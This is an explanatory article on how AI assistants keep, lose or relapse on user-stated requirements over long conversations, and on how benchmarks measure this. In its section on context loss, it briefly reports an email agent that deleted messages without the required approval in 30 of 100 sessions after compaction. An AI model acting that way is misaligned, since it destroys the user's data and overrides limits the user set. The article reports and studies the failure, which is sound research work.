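# Tracking explicit requirements across long technical conversations with AI assistants

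## Requirements in a long conversation and what it takes to keep them

Tracking requirements across a conversation means knowing, at any point, which requirements the assistant's next piece of work has to meet. A *requirement* is a condition the user has stated, such as a limit on response time or a ban on outside libraries. Research papers usually call this a "constraint". A short exchange needs no deliberate tracking because the conditions and the work are close together, but a conversation of dozens of messages does. People add conditions when they see a first attempt, change them when circumstances change, and sometimes withdraw them.

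*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) gives the everyday example of a user who wants a summary in bullet points, then asks for fewer than a hundred words, then asks for no bullets. The user asks another question before returning to the summary. The word limit should still hold and the bullets should be gone, even if the user's latest message mentions neither.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecPath* that a conversation only grows by appending, while the specification inside it can change at any time. A request for bullet points, for example, stays in the record word for word after the user has cancelled it. The user, the model, or a program between them therefore has to work out at each step which requirements still apply. Wu and colleagues call this inference "active-contract resolution" and place it before any question of skill, because even a flawless programmer will write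 the wrong program if they misjudge which requirements apply.

### What reaches the model

A language model takes in text and produces more text, both measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's full reply to it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, counts any commands the model runs while responding as part of the same turn. At each turn the model receives the earlier messages again along with the new one, so the input gets longer as the conversation goes on.

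The *context window* is the limit on how much text a model can work from at once. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and 200,000 for the others. Forty turns of plain talk would easily fit into a million tokens, but forty turns of programming may not, since file contents and command output fill the same window. Even within the window, accuracy and recall get worse as the token count rises, an effect that engineers call context rot.

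A *coding agent* is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands to complete software tasks. The model itself only writes text, including requests to run tools. The *harness*, the software around the model, carries out those requests, stores the history and assembles the input for each call to the model. In Anthropic's product, the model is Claude and the harness is Claude Code. Because the harness determines what the model reads, it can be the reason a requirement was missed.

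When a conversation's history no longer fits in the window, *compaction* replaces older parts with a summary so that the conversation can continue. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how the common coding agents do this. Once the history passes a threshold, such as 95% of the allowed window, the harness typically asks a model to summarise it. From then on, the harness sends the summary instead of the full transcript, which usually stays in storage. The next compaction works from the previous summary, so a requirement left out of one summary will also be missing from later ones unless somebody restates it or the harness fetches it from elsewhere.

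Going back to the full transcript for every query would avoid this, but it is slow and expensive. For a session with 800,000 tokens of history, Tirmazi and colleagues put a fresh summary by Claude Fable 5 at about $13 and 26 minutes. Chat interfaces can also use a cruder method, dropping the oldest messages from the context window first. In a design conversation, those messages often contain the ground rules. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that compaction may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation, and recommends a project file for rules that are meant to last.

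### Which statements count

Many instructions expire once the assistant has carried them out, but a *standing requirement* binds every later output until the user changes or withdraws it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, illustrate the difference with restaurants. "Find a Spanish restaurant" is an immediate request. Asking for only Spanish restaurants for the rest of the search sets a standing requirement, and a later message allowing French ones if no Spanish ones are available revises it. For their own test cases, Zhu and Yuan add that the requirement must be separable from the task at hand and always possible to satisfy. Real users' requirements may not meet these two conditions.

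One message often contains both a task and a standing rule. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wants an email to Sarah about running late, and who also wants to see the draft before anything goes out "from now on". Telling Sarah is the task, while the approval rule also applies to later emails. Wang and colleagues offer a test for telling the two apart. Removing the rule leaves the goal of the task intact but changes the range of acceptable ways to reach it.

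Users frequently leave out words like "from now on", which show how long an instruction applies. "Give me JSON" may refer to one file or to everything the program will ever write. The test dialogues in *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for following constraints over many turns, state the scope more carefully than most people do, with openings such as "In addition to the previous constraints" or "Forget all constraints provided earlier".

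A complaint that a stated requirement is unmet calls for work but doesn't change the list of requirements. Suppose a user of a drawing program asks for connecting lines that follow a shape when somebody drags it, and later reports that a line didn't move. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, treat the first message as a new requirement and the second as a report that a stated one is unmet.

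Tracking applies only to requirements that the user stated at an identifiable point in the conversation, so unspoken preferences are outside this subject. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests whether agents satisfy such preferences. A patient who asks the assistant to turn on "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment may still want emergency contacts to get through. An assistant that misses this has failed the patient, but it has not lost track of anything the patient said.

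### The active set

The *active set* is the collection of all requirements in force at a given turn, after every addition, change and withdrawal up to that point. Wu and colleagues give a rule for computing it, which in words is: take the previous set, remove whatever the user has just withdrawn or replaced, and add whatever the user has just introduced. In symbols,

*M*ₜ = (*M*ₜ₋₁ ∖ *D*ₜ) ∪ *A*ₜ

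where *M*ₜ is the active set after turn *t*, *D*ₜ holds the requirements that turn *t* puts out of force, and *A*ₜ holds those it brings into force. The sign ∖ means "without" and ∪ means "together with".

Every kind of change fits this form. An addition puts a requirement in *A*ₜ and leaves *D*ₜ empty, and a withdrawal does the reverse. A replacement uses both, with the old version in *D*ₜ and the new one in *A*ₜ. If the user repeats a requirement, the set stays the same, and "forget everything I said before" puts the entire previous set into *D*ₜ. Computing the new set is trivial, but deciding what belongs in *D*ₜ and *A*ₜ is hard because users write ordinary prose and do not label their messages.

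Withdrawn requirements are awkward to interpret. Wu and colleagues note that the absence of a request is not automatically a prohibition. When a user says that a feature is no longer necessary, the assistant no longer has to provide it, but does not necessarily have to remove it. Most users who say this probably do want the feature gone, but the assistant can only confirm that by asking.

### A logging service in forty turns

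In a hypothetical example, a developer spends forty turns with an assistant designing a logging service, which collects records of events from other programs. The developer states five requirements along the way.

| | Requirement | Stated | Later change | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Turn 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Standard library only | Turn 1 | None | In force | In force | In force |
| R2 | No personal data in logs | Turn 1 | None | In force | In force | In force |
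| R3 | 95th-percentile response under 200 ms | Turn 6 | None | In force | In force | In force |
| R4 | Output format | Turn 9, as CSV | Turn 23, to JSON | CSV | JSON | JSON |
| R5 | Temporary debug endpoint | Turn 12 | Withdrawn at turn 30 | Not yet stated | In force | Withdrawn |

R1 limits the code to the modules that come with the programming language. R3 requires that at least 95% of requests get an answer in under 200 milliseconds. CSV and JSON are text formats for data, and the debug endpoint is an address where the developer can inspect the running service.

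At turn 10 the active set is R1, R2, R3 and the CSV version of R4. At turn 23 the developer replaces the CSV format with JSON, which puts "CSV" in *D*₂₃ and "JSON" in *A*₂₃ and leaves the other requirements unchanged. By turn 25 the developer has also added R5, so the active set is R1, R2, R3, the JSON version of R4, and R5. At turn 30 the developer says the debug endpoint is no longer necessary, which puts R5 in *D*₃₀. The active set at turn 35 is R1, R2, R3 and the JSON version of R4.

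An assistant that carried forward everything in the transcript would reach turn 35 with two incompatible formats and an endpoint nobody wants. *TurnFlow* (2026) tests for this mistake with an anniversary dinner that starts with several guest restrictions, two of which later cease to apply. An assistant that followed only the latest message would lose R1 and R2, which the developer stated once, thirty-four turns earlier, and saw no reason to repeat.

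Another developer might start a new conversation at this point and state the four surviving requirements in one message. The active requirements would be identical, so the resulting service should meet them too. Wu and colleagues test coding agents by comparing a direct history like this with a roundabout one.

### Five ways to fail

Suppose the service breaks one of the developer's rules at turn 35. There are five possible causes, and they require different remedies.

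The assistant may have *never registered* the requirement. R2 came in the first message, perhaps as half a sentence after a long project description, and the assistant's behaviour never reflected it. Systems that keep a separate list of standing instructions can fail in the same way, because some component has to recognise which instructions belong on it. In *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), that component caught about 89% of the lasting instructions in a test set, and any instruction it missed dropped out of the persistent part of the model's input.

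An assistant can also register a requirement correctly and later have it *lost from context*. The assistant follows R1 for twenty turns, then the harness compacts the conversation into a summary that describes the service in detail but omits the ban on outside libraries. The loss is easy to overlook because work continues smoothly. Wang and colleagues observed this with an agent that was allowed to read an inbox but told to wait before acting. It deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction, and in none before.

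Some requirements are *remembered but broken*. Asked about its instructions, the assistant correctly recites "standard library only", but its next reply imports an outside package. Zhu and Yuan found this pattern behind most of the failures in their tests. It misleads users, who take the correct answer as evidence that the assistant is following the rule. Repeating the rule may help, even though the assistant still had its text.

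*Relapse* is behaviour that still follows a requirement the user has withdrawn or replaced. For example, the assistant relapses if, at turn 35, it writes a new version of the service and puts the debug endpoint back in or writes the logs as CSV. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, describes a coding assistant that was told to define a helper function called audit_log in every solution. It was still defining the function several turns after the user withdrew the instruction, sometimes beside a comment that the function was gone. Zhu counts only what the code does, so mentioning the old rule to explain its removal is not a relapse. An assistant can satisfy every requirement in the active set and still relapse, and checking only that set will miss such a relapse. Zhu, like Varshney and Yadav, therefore keeps a second list for requirements that no longer apply.

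In the last type, a requirement that has held for many turns is *broken by a later edit*, which can happen without any lapse of memory. For example, the service answers within 200 milliseconds at turn 8, but the switch to JSON at turn 23 adds processing to each request and R3 now fails, although the developer only asked about the format. Programmers call this a regression. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why coding is so prone to it. A poor answer in a chat can often be corrected in the next message, whereas a coding agent's early decisions become file layouts, data schemas and interfaces that all later work has to build on. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, 11.4% of requirements that had been working failed at a later check. They conclude that an agent should stop only when the complete set of active requirements passes, not as soon as the latest fault is fixed.

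These failures can look alike in the finished code. If the service imports an outside package, nobody can tell from the code alone whether the assistant never registered R1, lost it in a summary or ignored it. The categories that Shen and colleagues use for failed rounds of coding have a similar problem. They separate context loss, regression and stale behaviour left over from a superseded requirement, but "missed active requirement" could cover both a rule that the agent never took in and one that it could have quoted on request.

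Systems engineers guard against such losses with *requirements traceability*, the practice of linking each requirement to its source and to the work and tests that satisfy it. For R3, a record would link the requirement to turn 6, the code that answers requests, and the test that times that code.

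## Measuring whether requirements are kept

To test whether a model keeps requirements, researchers run a conversation in which they know which requirements apply at every turn, and check the model's replies against them. The earliest tests of this kind had a single turn. IFEval, from 2023, used 25 types of instruction that a short program could check, such as a word count or a required keyword. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models now score close to perfect on IFEval. The online overview *Multi-Turn Instruction Following* traces multi-turn tests back to MT-Bench, a 2023 set of 80 two-turn dialogues graded by GPT-4. Multi-IF extended IFEval's prompts to three turns in 2024, and *SEQUOR* reached fifty turns in 2026.

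### Designing the conversation

Test designers can write requirements from templates or collect them from real users. Templates make checking easy because each can be paired with a program, such as a keyword counter for a requirement to use a keyword three times. Real requirements are closer to what people ask for, but most need cleaning. *SEQUOR* used a language model to extract requirements from a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Filters then removed duplicates, requirements on which several judges could not agree, and requirements that suit only a few kinds of task. The remaining 1,446 requirements concern language, style, format and length. Few concern technical content, because the last filter removes requirements such as defining a Python function.

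Scores depend heavily on the kind of requirement. Xu and colleagues found that 14 models met, on average, 90.6% of broad instructions such as keeping a persona, but 37.5% of format constraints that a program could check. Many of these constraints demand unusual precision, such as placing a keyword at an exact word position. It is therefore hard to compare two headline scores without reading a few of the requirements behind each.

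Requirements can arrive all at once or over time. *SEQUOR* runs the same user questions under five schedules: one requirement at the start, three at the start, one that the user replaces every five or ten turns, a gradual build-up to three, and a random mixture. In all five, the user never withdraws a requirement without replacing it. The scripts by Varshney and Yadav do include withdrawals, and half of them also contain an unrelated request followed by a return to the task. A test that only adds requirements rewards a model that never drops one, and it cannot detect whether a model returns to a requirement that the user has withdrawn or replaced.

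The number of turns limits what a test can find. Xu and colleagues saw no decline between four and ten turns, but they note that *SEQUOR* finds a decline over fifty turns. EvolIF, the benchmark in *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025), has no fixed length and keeps producing new user messages until the model fails three turns in a row.

Software almost always plays the user in these tests. A fixed script sends every tested model the same messages, but it cannot react to the model's replies. A language model playing the user can react, but it may distort a requirement when rewording it. Xu and colleagues therefore use a program to check that the reworded message keeps every number and quoted phrase. In EvolIF, a program decides which requirements change, and the language model only puts the change into words.

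The designer also has to decide who writes the assistant's earlier replies. Xu and colleagues had strong models write them in advance, so that each tested model supplies only the final reply. This makes rankings fairer because every model gets the same history, but it doesn't show how a model handles its own earlier mistakes, as it would have to in real use. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much those mistakes matter in tasks whose details the user reveals gradually. They replayed 2,973 finished conversations with the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". This raised final scores by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in 237 conversations selected because they had gone badly, replacing just one earlier reply, if it was the right one, improved the result in 63.7% of cases.

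### Scoring the replies

Most scores are computed from the same yes-or-no verdicts. Let *v*ᵣₜ be 1 if the reply at turn *t* satisfies requirement *r*, and 0 otherwise. Let *n*ₜ be the number of requirements in the active set at that turn. The last column of the table applies each score to the earlier logging service example. It assumes a forty-turn conversation in which the only fault is an outside library that the assistant adds at turn 35 and removes at turn 36.

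| Score | Formula | Logging service |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active requirements met | *S*ₜ = (sum of *v*ᵣₜ over the active set) / *n*ₜ | 75% at turn 35 |
| All requirements met | *A*ₜ = product of *v*ᵣₜ over the active set | 0 at turn 35, 1 at every other turn |
| Whole-conversation success | *C* = *A*₁ × *A*₂ × … × *A*ₜ, up to the last turn | 0 |
| Turns before first failure | *F* = number of turns before *A*ₜ first equals 0 | 34 |

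The same conversation can look nearly perfect or like a complete failure, depending on whether it is scored by the share of requirements met or by whether all of them were met. Varshney and Yadav report that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, met 79% of active requirements but got through only 27.5% of conversations without a fault. The share of requirements met is useful for diagnosis because it gives credit for partial work. The all-met score, which *SEQUOR* reports for each turn, is better suited to a user who needs code that meets every condition.

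Stopping a test at the first failure suits work in which one violation spoils everything after it, but it doesn't show whether the model would have recovered. Jia and colleagues therefore allow three consecutive failures, and report the longest run of turns without a failure and the share of failed turns followed by a successful one.

*Retention* follows a single requirement through time. It is the share of outputs that still satisfy the requirement some number of turns after the user stated it:

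retention at distance *k* = (outputs that satisfy the requirement *k* turns later) / (outputs checked *k* turns later)

A curve that falls as *k* grows suggests that older requirements fade, provided that the designer has ruled out other causes.

All of these scores cover only the active requirements, so they miss relapse. Varshney and Yadav measure relapse separately, as the share of withdrawn requirements that a reply still satisfies, and they count a conversation as successful only if that share is zero in every reply.

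### How small failure rates add up

Suppose that an assistant keeps each of three requirements 97% of the time and that failures are independent. The chance that one reply meets all three is

0.97³ ≈ 0.913, or about 91%,

and the chance that fifty replies in a row do so is

0.97¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.010, or about 1%.

On average, the first failure would come between the eleventh and twelfth turns. To have an even chance of completing fifty turns without a failure, the assistant would have to keep each requirement slightly more than 99.5% of the time.

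In practice, failures within a single reply tend to occur together, because some requests make every requirement hard to meet and others make them all easy. In tests by Xu and colleagues, most models passed between 16% and 41% of tasks with one format constraint, and their pass rates fell to about a third of that when tasks had three. If the failures had been independent, even the best of these models would have fallen to about a sixth of its one-constraint rate.

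Failures also cluster across turns. A forbidden import stays in a file until somebody removes it, and a difficult combination of requirements stays in force until the user changes it. On EvolIF, GPT-5 succeeded in 73% of turns overall but in only 29% of turns that followed a failure. The stopping rule exaggerates that gap because it ends a conversation after three failures in a row. Conversation length is better evidence of clustering. If GPT-5 had failed at the same rate but independently on each turn, its conversations would have lasted about 68 turns on average, but they lasted about 19.

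A per-turn average can't show what share of conversations are flawless, because failures can cluster in some conversations. If a model keeps requirements at 91% of turns and its failures are independent, about 1% of fifty-turn conversations will be flawless. If it instead fails at every turn in 9% of conversations and never in the rest, 91% will be flawless. A test report should therefore give the share of flawless conversations directly, along with the per-turn score over time, since an average doesn't show the decline that *SEQUOR* found in long conversations.

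### Checkers and model judges

A *checker* is a program that decides whether an output satisfies one requirement. In the logging service, a checker for R1 could list the imported packages, one for R3 could time the requests, and one for R4 could try to read the output as JSON. Checkers give the same result every time and take almost no effort to rerun, so tests of coding agents can repeat the old checks at each new stage. They can contain bugs, and they only cover conditions that somebody can express in code. R2, the ban on personal data in logs, is harder to check, because a program may detect an email address but miss a sentence that identifies a patient.

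For such cases researchers use a *model judge*, a language model that reads the output and decides whether it satisfies the requirement. They also need to test the judge itself. *SEQUOR* paired 500 requirements with 500 tasks and had two commercial models write two answers to each pair, one meant to satisfy the requirement and one meant to violate it. The judge it chose, GPT-oss-120B, was right 93.55% of the time. It recognised 98.8% of the violations but only 88.3% of the compliant answers, and the other three candidate judges showed the same imbalance.

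Two features of this test could have distorted the result. People inspected only some of the answers, so a few "compliant" ones may have broken their requirement, in which case the judge was right to reject them. Deliberate violations are also likely to be blatant, and so easier to detect. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary replies from 16 models, and human annotators labelled those that no script could check. It measured judges by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.91 on requirements that replies had met and only 0.68 on those they had violated. People scored 0.92 and 0.74.

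The rarity of violations probably does not explain the whole gap. F1 tends to be lower for the rarer outcome, and only a quarter of the labels were violations, but with the error rates from *SEQUOR* and the same mix of labels, a judge would still score roughly 0.85 on violations. Ordinary violations seem harder to catch than staged ones, and Wen and colleagues found judges weakest on requirements about style and social situation.

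A single accuracy figure can hide a judge's failure to catch violations. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked 555 of 653 requirements as fully met, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be 85% accurate and catch no violations. The benchmark also puts each question to a judge five times and counts how often the verdict changes. More accurate judges were not always more consistent.

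Scores also depend on the judge. Xu and colleagues had three judges grade identical replies, and a model's score varied by 7.1 points on average, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. They conclude that such scores are good for comparing models under the same judge, but that an absolute score means little unless the reader knows which judge produced it.

### What judge errors do to a violation rate

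A judge's false alarms matter most when real violations are rare. Let *v* be the true share of violations, *d* the share of real violations that the judge catches, and *f* the share of compliant outputs that it wrongly marks as violations. The measured share is

*m* = *d* × *v* + *f* × (1 − *v*).

For the *SEQUOR* judge, *d* is 98.8% and *f* is 11.5%. (The remaining 0.2% of verdicts on compliant answers were unreadable.) If an assistant really violates a requirement 3% of the time, the judge will report

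0.988 × 0.03 + 0.115 × 0.97 ≈ 0.141, or about 14%.

About four in five of the reported violations would be false alarms. Judging errors distort the all-met score even more. If three requirements are active and the errors are independent, an assistant that never broke a rule would be scored as meeting all three in only 69% of turns (0.885³).

Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

*v* = (*m* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

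*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978 and also applies to imperfect medical tests. *d* and *f* are estimated from a sample of outputs that people have labelled, and the sample must be large enough to make those estimates precise. In the example above, an error of two percentage points in *f* would move the corrected rate from 3% to either less than 1% or about 5%.

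Each model under comparison also needs its own labelled sample, because a judge may grade one model's answers more accurately than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology exam questions. For one judge, the difference *d* − *f* was 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, applying the same judge error rates to both models led to a confident conclusion in favour of the wrong model.

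Measured trends within one model are more reliable than absolute levels. If *d* and *f* stay constant, judge errors cannot create a false decline, and with the values above, a true drop of 10 points would be measured as 8.7 points. *d* and *f* could change if late replies differ from early ones in ways that confuse the judge, so the labelled sample should include both early and late replies.

### Controls

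A model that breaks a requirement after forty turns may be unable to meet it under any conditions, so a low score does not by itself show that the conversation caused the failure. A *single-turn baseline* tests for this by stating the same active requirements in one fresh message. If the assistant is told not to import outside libraries and does so there too, the conversation did not cause the failure. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to general answer quality by pairing every conversation with a single prompt that makes the same final request. A judge preferred GPT-5 Chat's answer from the conversation in 40.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

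Conversations are also longer than single prompts, and length alone can hurt performance. A *length-matched control* gives the model an input of similar size without the feature under study. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) uses two, one with irrelevant earlier turns and one with all the user's turns in a single long prompt. The long prompt lowered performance somewhat, but the real conversation lowered it much more. Li and colleagues replaced each old reply with either a single "Acknowledged" or the word repeated to match the reply's length. Scores rose by 0.069 with the short filler and 0.068 with the long one, so the benefit of removing the old replies did not come from shortening the input.

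Filler needs to be chosen carefully because its content also affects performance. *MT-OSC* (2026) found that adding one or two off-topic turns reduced performance by about 8%, while two other kinds of extra turn reduced it by about 3% or less. A control full of distractions therefore measures the effect of distraction as well as length.

Some requirements are so easy that a model will meet them without being told to. Varshney and Yadav measured how often this happens, the *chance rate*, by giving a model the same tasks with no requirements. About 95% of its replies avoided a word such as "very" without a rule against it. If adding the rule had no effect, replies would still comply 95% of the time, and a score of 97% would represent only two-fifths of the possible improvement over chance. Accidental compliance is a bigger problem when measuring relapse, because it looks as if the model is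 still following a withdrawn rule. Varshney and Yadav therefore count relapse only for requirements with a chance rate of 10% or less. The filter in *SEQUOR* allows rates of up to 30%.

Finally, the designer needs proof that all the requirements can be met together, since requirements that are harmless separately may conflict on a particular task. The designer can start by ruling out obvious contradictions, such as all capitals with all lowercase, but the most convincing proof is an actual reply that meets every requirement. *SEQUOR* keeps a set of three requirements if such replies were found for at least 70% of the sample tasks, so some sets may still be impossible to meet on particular tasks. Xu and colleagues require such a reply for every task and give a strong model up to eight attempts to produce it.

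This method selects tasks that suit the model used to solve them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the passing replies for all the tasks built on broader instructions, served as one of the three judges, and then ranked first on those tasks. It may be the best model at them, but a designer can remove the doubt by choosing a solver and judges that are not among the models being tested.

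## How well chat models keep standing requirements

The most detailed evidence on long chats comes from *SEQUOR*, which tested eleven models in 1,400 conversations of fifty turns each. A language model wrote fifty questions for each of 200 fictional people, based on an ordinary day in that person's life. The researchers ran each set of questions seven times because they tested five schedules for introducing requirements, two of them at intervals of both five and ten turns. The requirements came from real chats and include "Don't use any pronouns" and "Communicate completely in Dutch".

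No question depends on an earlier answer, and the simulated user never points out a mistake. The results therefore show what happens when a user states a requirement and then relies on the model to keep it. Ten of the eleven models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the other is Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

### The decline over fifty turns

The table shows the fall in the success rate (the all-met score) between turn 1 and turn 50, in percentage points.

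| Schedule | Average of eleven models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Smallest and largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement from the start | 26.1 | 10.5 | 4.5 and 54.5 |
| Three requirements from the start | 37.5 | 24.4 | 16.5 and 62.0 |
| One requirement, replaced every ten turns | 22.7 | 11.5 | 7.5 and 45.5 |
| One requirement, with two more added ten turns apart | 65.4 | 40.0 | 40.0 and 93.5 |
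| Random additions and replacements | 27.2 | 9.0 | 9.0 and 48.0 |

*SEQUOR* reports these falls with a percent sign, but they are percentage-point differences between two success rates, not relative declines. For example, a model that goes from 90% to 64% has lost 26 points, which is 29% of its initial rate. Nearly all the figures for individual models are multiples of half a point, which fits this reading because each success rate is a share of 200 conversations. The headline figure for added requirements is 63 points, apparently because it also includes the version with five-turn intervals.

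The fall for added requirements looks worse than it is, because those conversations start with one requirement and end with three. But even after the third requirement arrived, they did worse than conversations that had all three from the start, so stating the requirements one at a time led to more failures than stating them together. The researchers suspect that models have trouble retaining the older requirements or combining them with the new ones. Another possible cause is that the model imitates the ten or twenty replies already in the conversation, which were written without the latest requirement.

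Replacing a requirement brought the average success rate back to about its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41. A long transcript therefore does not prevent a model from following a fresh instruction. But the success rate then fell faster than it had after the first instruction. By turn 50, nine turns after the last replacement, it was 23 points below its first-turn level. With a single requirement that never changed, the rate fell 26 points over 49 turns.

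In most cases the requirement was still in the model's input when the model broke it. Conversations averaged between 25,000 and 41,000 tokens, depending on the schedule, and most of the models accept at least 128,000. Some conversations exceeded the model's context window and lost their oldest messages, possibly including the requirement. This loss cannot explain the 27-point fall on the random schedule, where every active requirement was at most fifteen turns old.

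Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best overall. It lost 9 to 12 points on the schedules with one requirement or a random mixture, but it ended below 60% on both schedules that finished with three requirements. GLM-4.7-Flash lost less than Gemini with a single requirement, 4.5 points, but a model can lose few points and still have a low success rate. On the random schedule, only Gemini and Qwen3-235B stayed above 70% throughout.

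A model's size doesn't reliably predict how many points it will lose. Qwen3-4B lost 12.5 points with a single requirement, while GPT-oss-120B, which is about thirty times as large, lost 35.5. Correcting for the judge's errors would raise the average loss with a single requirement from 26 points to about 30.

### How long a conversation lasts before the user gives up

In EvolIF, the benchmark by Jia and colleagues, the simulated user ends the conversation after the model fails three turns in a row. Until then, the user may continue the current topic, start a new one or return to an old one, and each topic has its own changing requirements. A model that keeps doing well therefore faces a longer and more complicated conversation.

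Across 150 conversations, those with GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and those with Gemini 3 Pro lasted 16.4. The averages for the other eight models ranged from 7.9 to 11.8. These figures include the three failures that end each conversation, so they overstate how long a user would be satisfied. GPT-5's longest run of faultless replies averaged 8.8 turns, and the other eight models averaged 4.8 or fewer.

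Jia and colleagues also scored the models on conversations that ended at the first failure, as they might with a user who leaves after one mistake. The score for each turn was the share of requirements the model met, and these were added up. Every turn before the failure scored 1, so GPT-5's total of 7.03 means its first failure came between turns 7 and 8 on average. Llama 4 Maverick's total was 2.02, which puts its first failure between turns 2 and 3.

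All ten models lost conversations fastest around turns 4 to 5 and 11 to 12. Jia and colleagues interpret these points as a shared limit on how much complexity the models can handle. The first drop is partly due to the stopping rule, since no conversation can end before turn 3. The second may reflect the test material, since all the models were tested on the same 150 scripts, so a cluster of difficult requests would have affected them all.

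The turn counts also depend on the *system prompt*, a message before the conversation that tells the model how to behave. In a sample of 50 conversations, Gemini 3 Pro lasted 15.6 turns with a system prompt that explained the task and 11.0 without it. Llama 4 Maverick lasted slightly longer without it.

### Retaining an instruction from the first message

*MultiChallenge* (Deshpande, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, 2025) used shorter conversations, of at most about a dozen turns, and scored only the final reply. One of its four categories, *instruction retention*, tests whether the model still follows an instruction from the user's first message. The others test whether the model uses facts the user mentioned earlier, revises a document correctly over several rounds, and stays consistent with its own previous replies.

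When *MultiChallenge* was released, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 41.4%. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran, March 2026) reported 65.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. In April 2026, Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard listed Muse Spark, a new entry, at 75.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro at 69.2%. All three shared first place because their margins of error overlap.

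These scores are averages over all four categories, so Muse Spark's 75.5% is not its instruction retention rate. Gupta and colleagues report that instruction retention and memory for the user's facts improved most. Document revision remained the hardest category, with an average score of about 38.5% and a best of 57.5%. This matters to anyone who develops a specification with an assistant over many drafts.

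Part of the rise since 2025 comes from how the benchmark's designers chose its examples. They kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models failed it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the six. A later model would probably have scored higher even if it were no better, because the designers hadn't chosen the examples for its failures. Scale Labs acknowledges this bias. The 2026 update also changed the judge and revised 54 tasks, although Gupta and colleagues maintain that the benchmark is as difficult as before.

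Comparisons between models on the current leaderboard avoid most of these problems. The Gemini Pro models have improved, from 53.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 71.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The GPT models improved less at first, from 63.2% for GPT-5 to 63.4% for GPT-5.1.

All the models in these three benchmarks came out before September 2026, so the results do not directly show how well the newest models keep requirements.

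### Which requirements break first

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that models follow prohibitions less as a conversation goes on but keep following positive instructions. In the experiment, a model investigated a fault in a web application. At turn 2 it read a file with eight rules, three requiring something in every reply and five forbidding something. After further routine requests, at a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident. A program checked the report against each rule.

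The table shows the share of reports that kept each rule when the request came at turn 5 and at turn 25. Each figure comes from thirty runs.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with a set phrase | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
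| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| No headings | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

A fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, kept every rule at both turns. For the other three, the evidence that prohibitions are kept less well than positive instructions comes mostly from the rule on bullet points, with some from Mistral's use of code blocks. These models mostly kept the other prohibitions. Only Mistral's results clearly fit the paper's title. Qwen broke one of the positive instructions more than half the time from the start, and its average compliance at turn 25 was 79% for prohibitions and 78% for positive instructions.

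A better explanation may be that a model is more likely to break a rule when it forbids something the model would otherwise do. Models tend to use bullet points, especially in incident reports, but they can easily avoid "however". Rules that require something have another advantage, which Gamage discusses but could not isolate. Each time the model writes "STATUS:" at the top of a reply, it leaves an example it can copy in later replies, whereas a reply without bullet points contains no visible reminder of the rule.

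The ten models tested in EvolIF also did well at avoiding forbidden words, succeeding in 89% of cases on average, with GPT-5 at 99%. They did worst when they had to use a keyword an exact number of times. GPT-5 did this in 91% of cases, but seven of the ten models did so in less than 30%. Rules about capital letters and length were the next hardest. Jia and colleagues point out that a model has to keep count or plan ahead to meet such requirements, whereas leaving out a word is a simple yes-or-no matter.

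The EvolIF averages pool all turns, so they show which requirements models break most often but not which ones models stop following soonest. These can be different requirements. In the table above, Qwen's compliance with the closing-phrase rule was weak at turn 5 and only somewhat weaker at turn 25, while its compliance with the bullet-point rule started higher and fell sharply.

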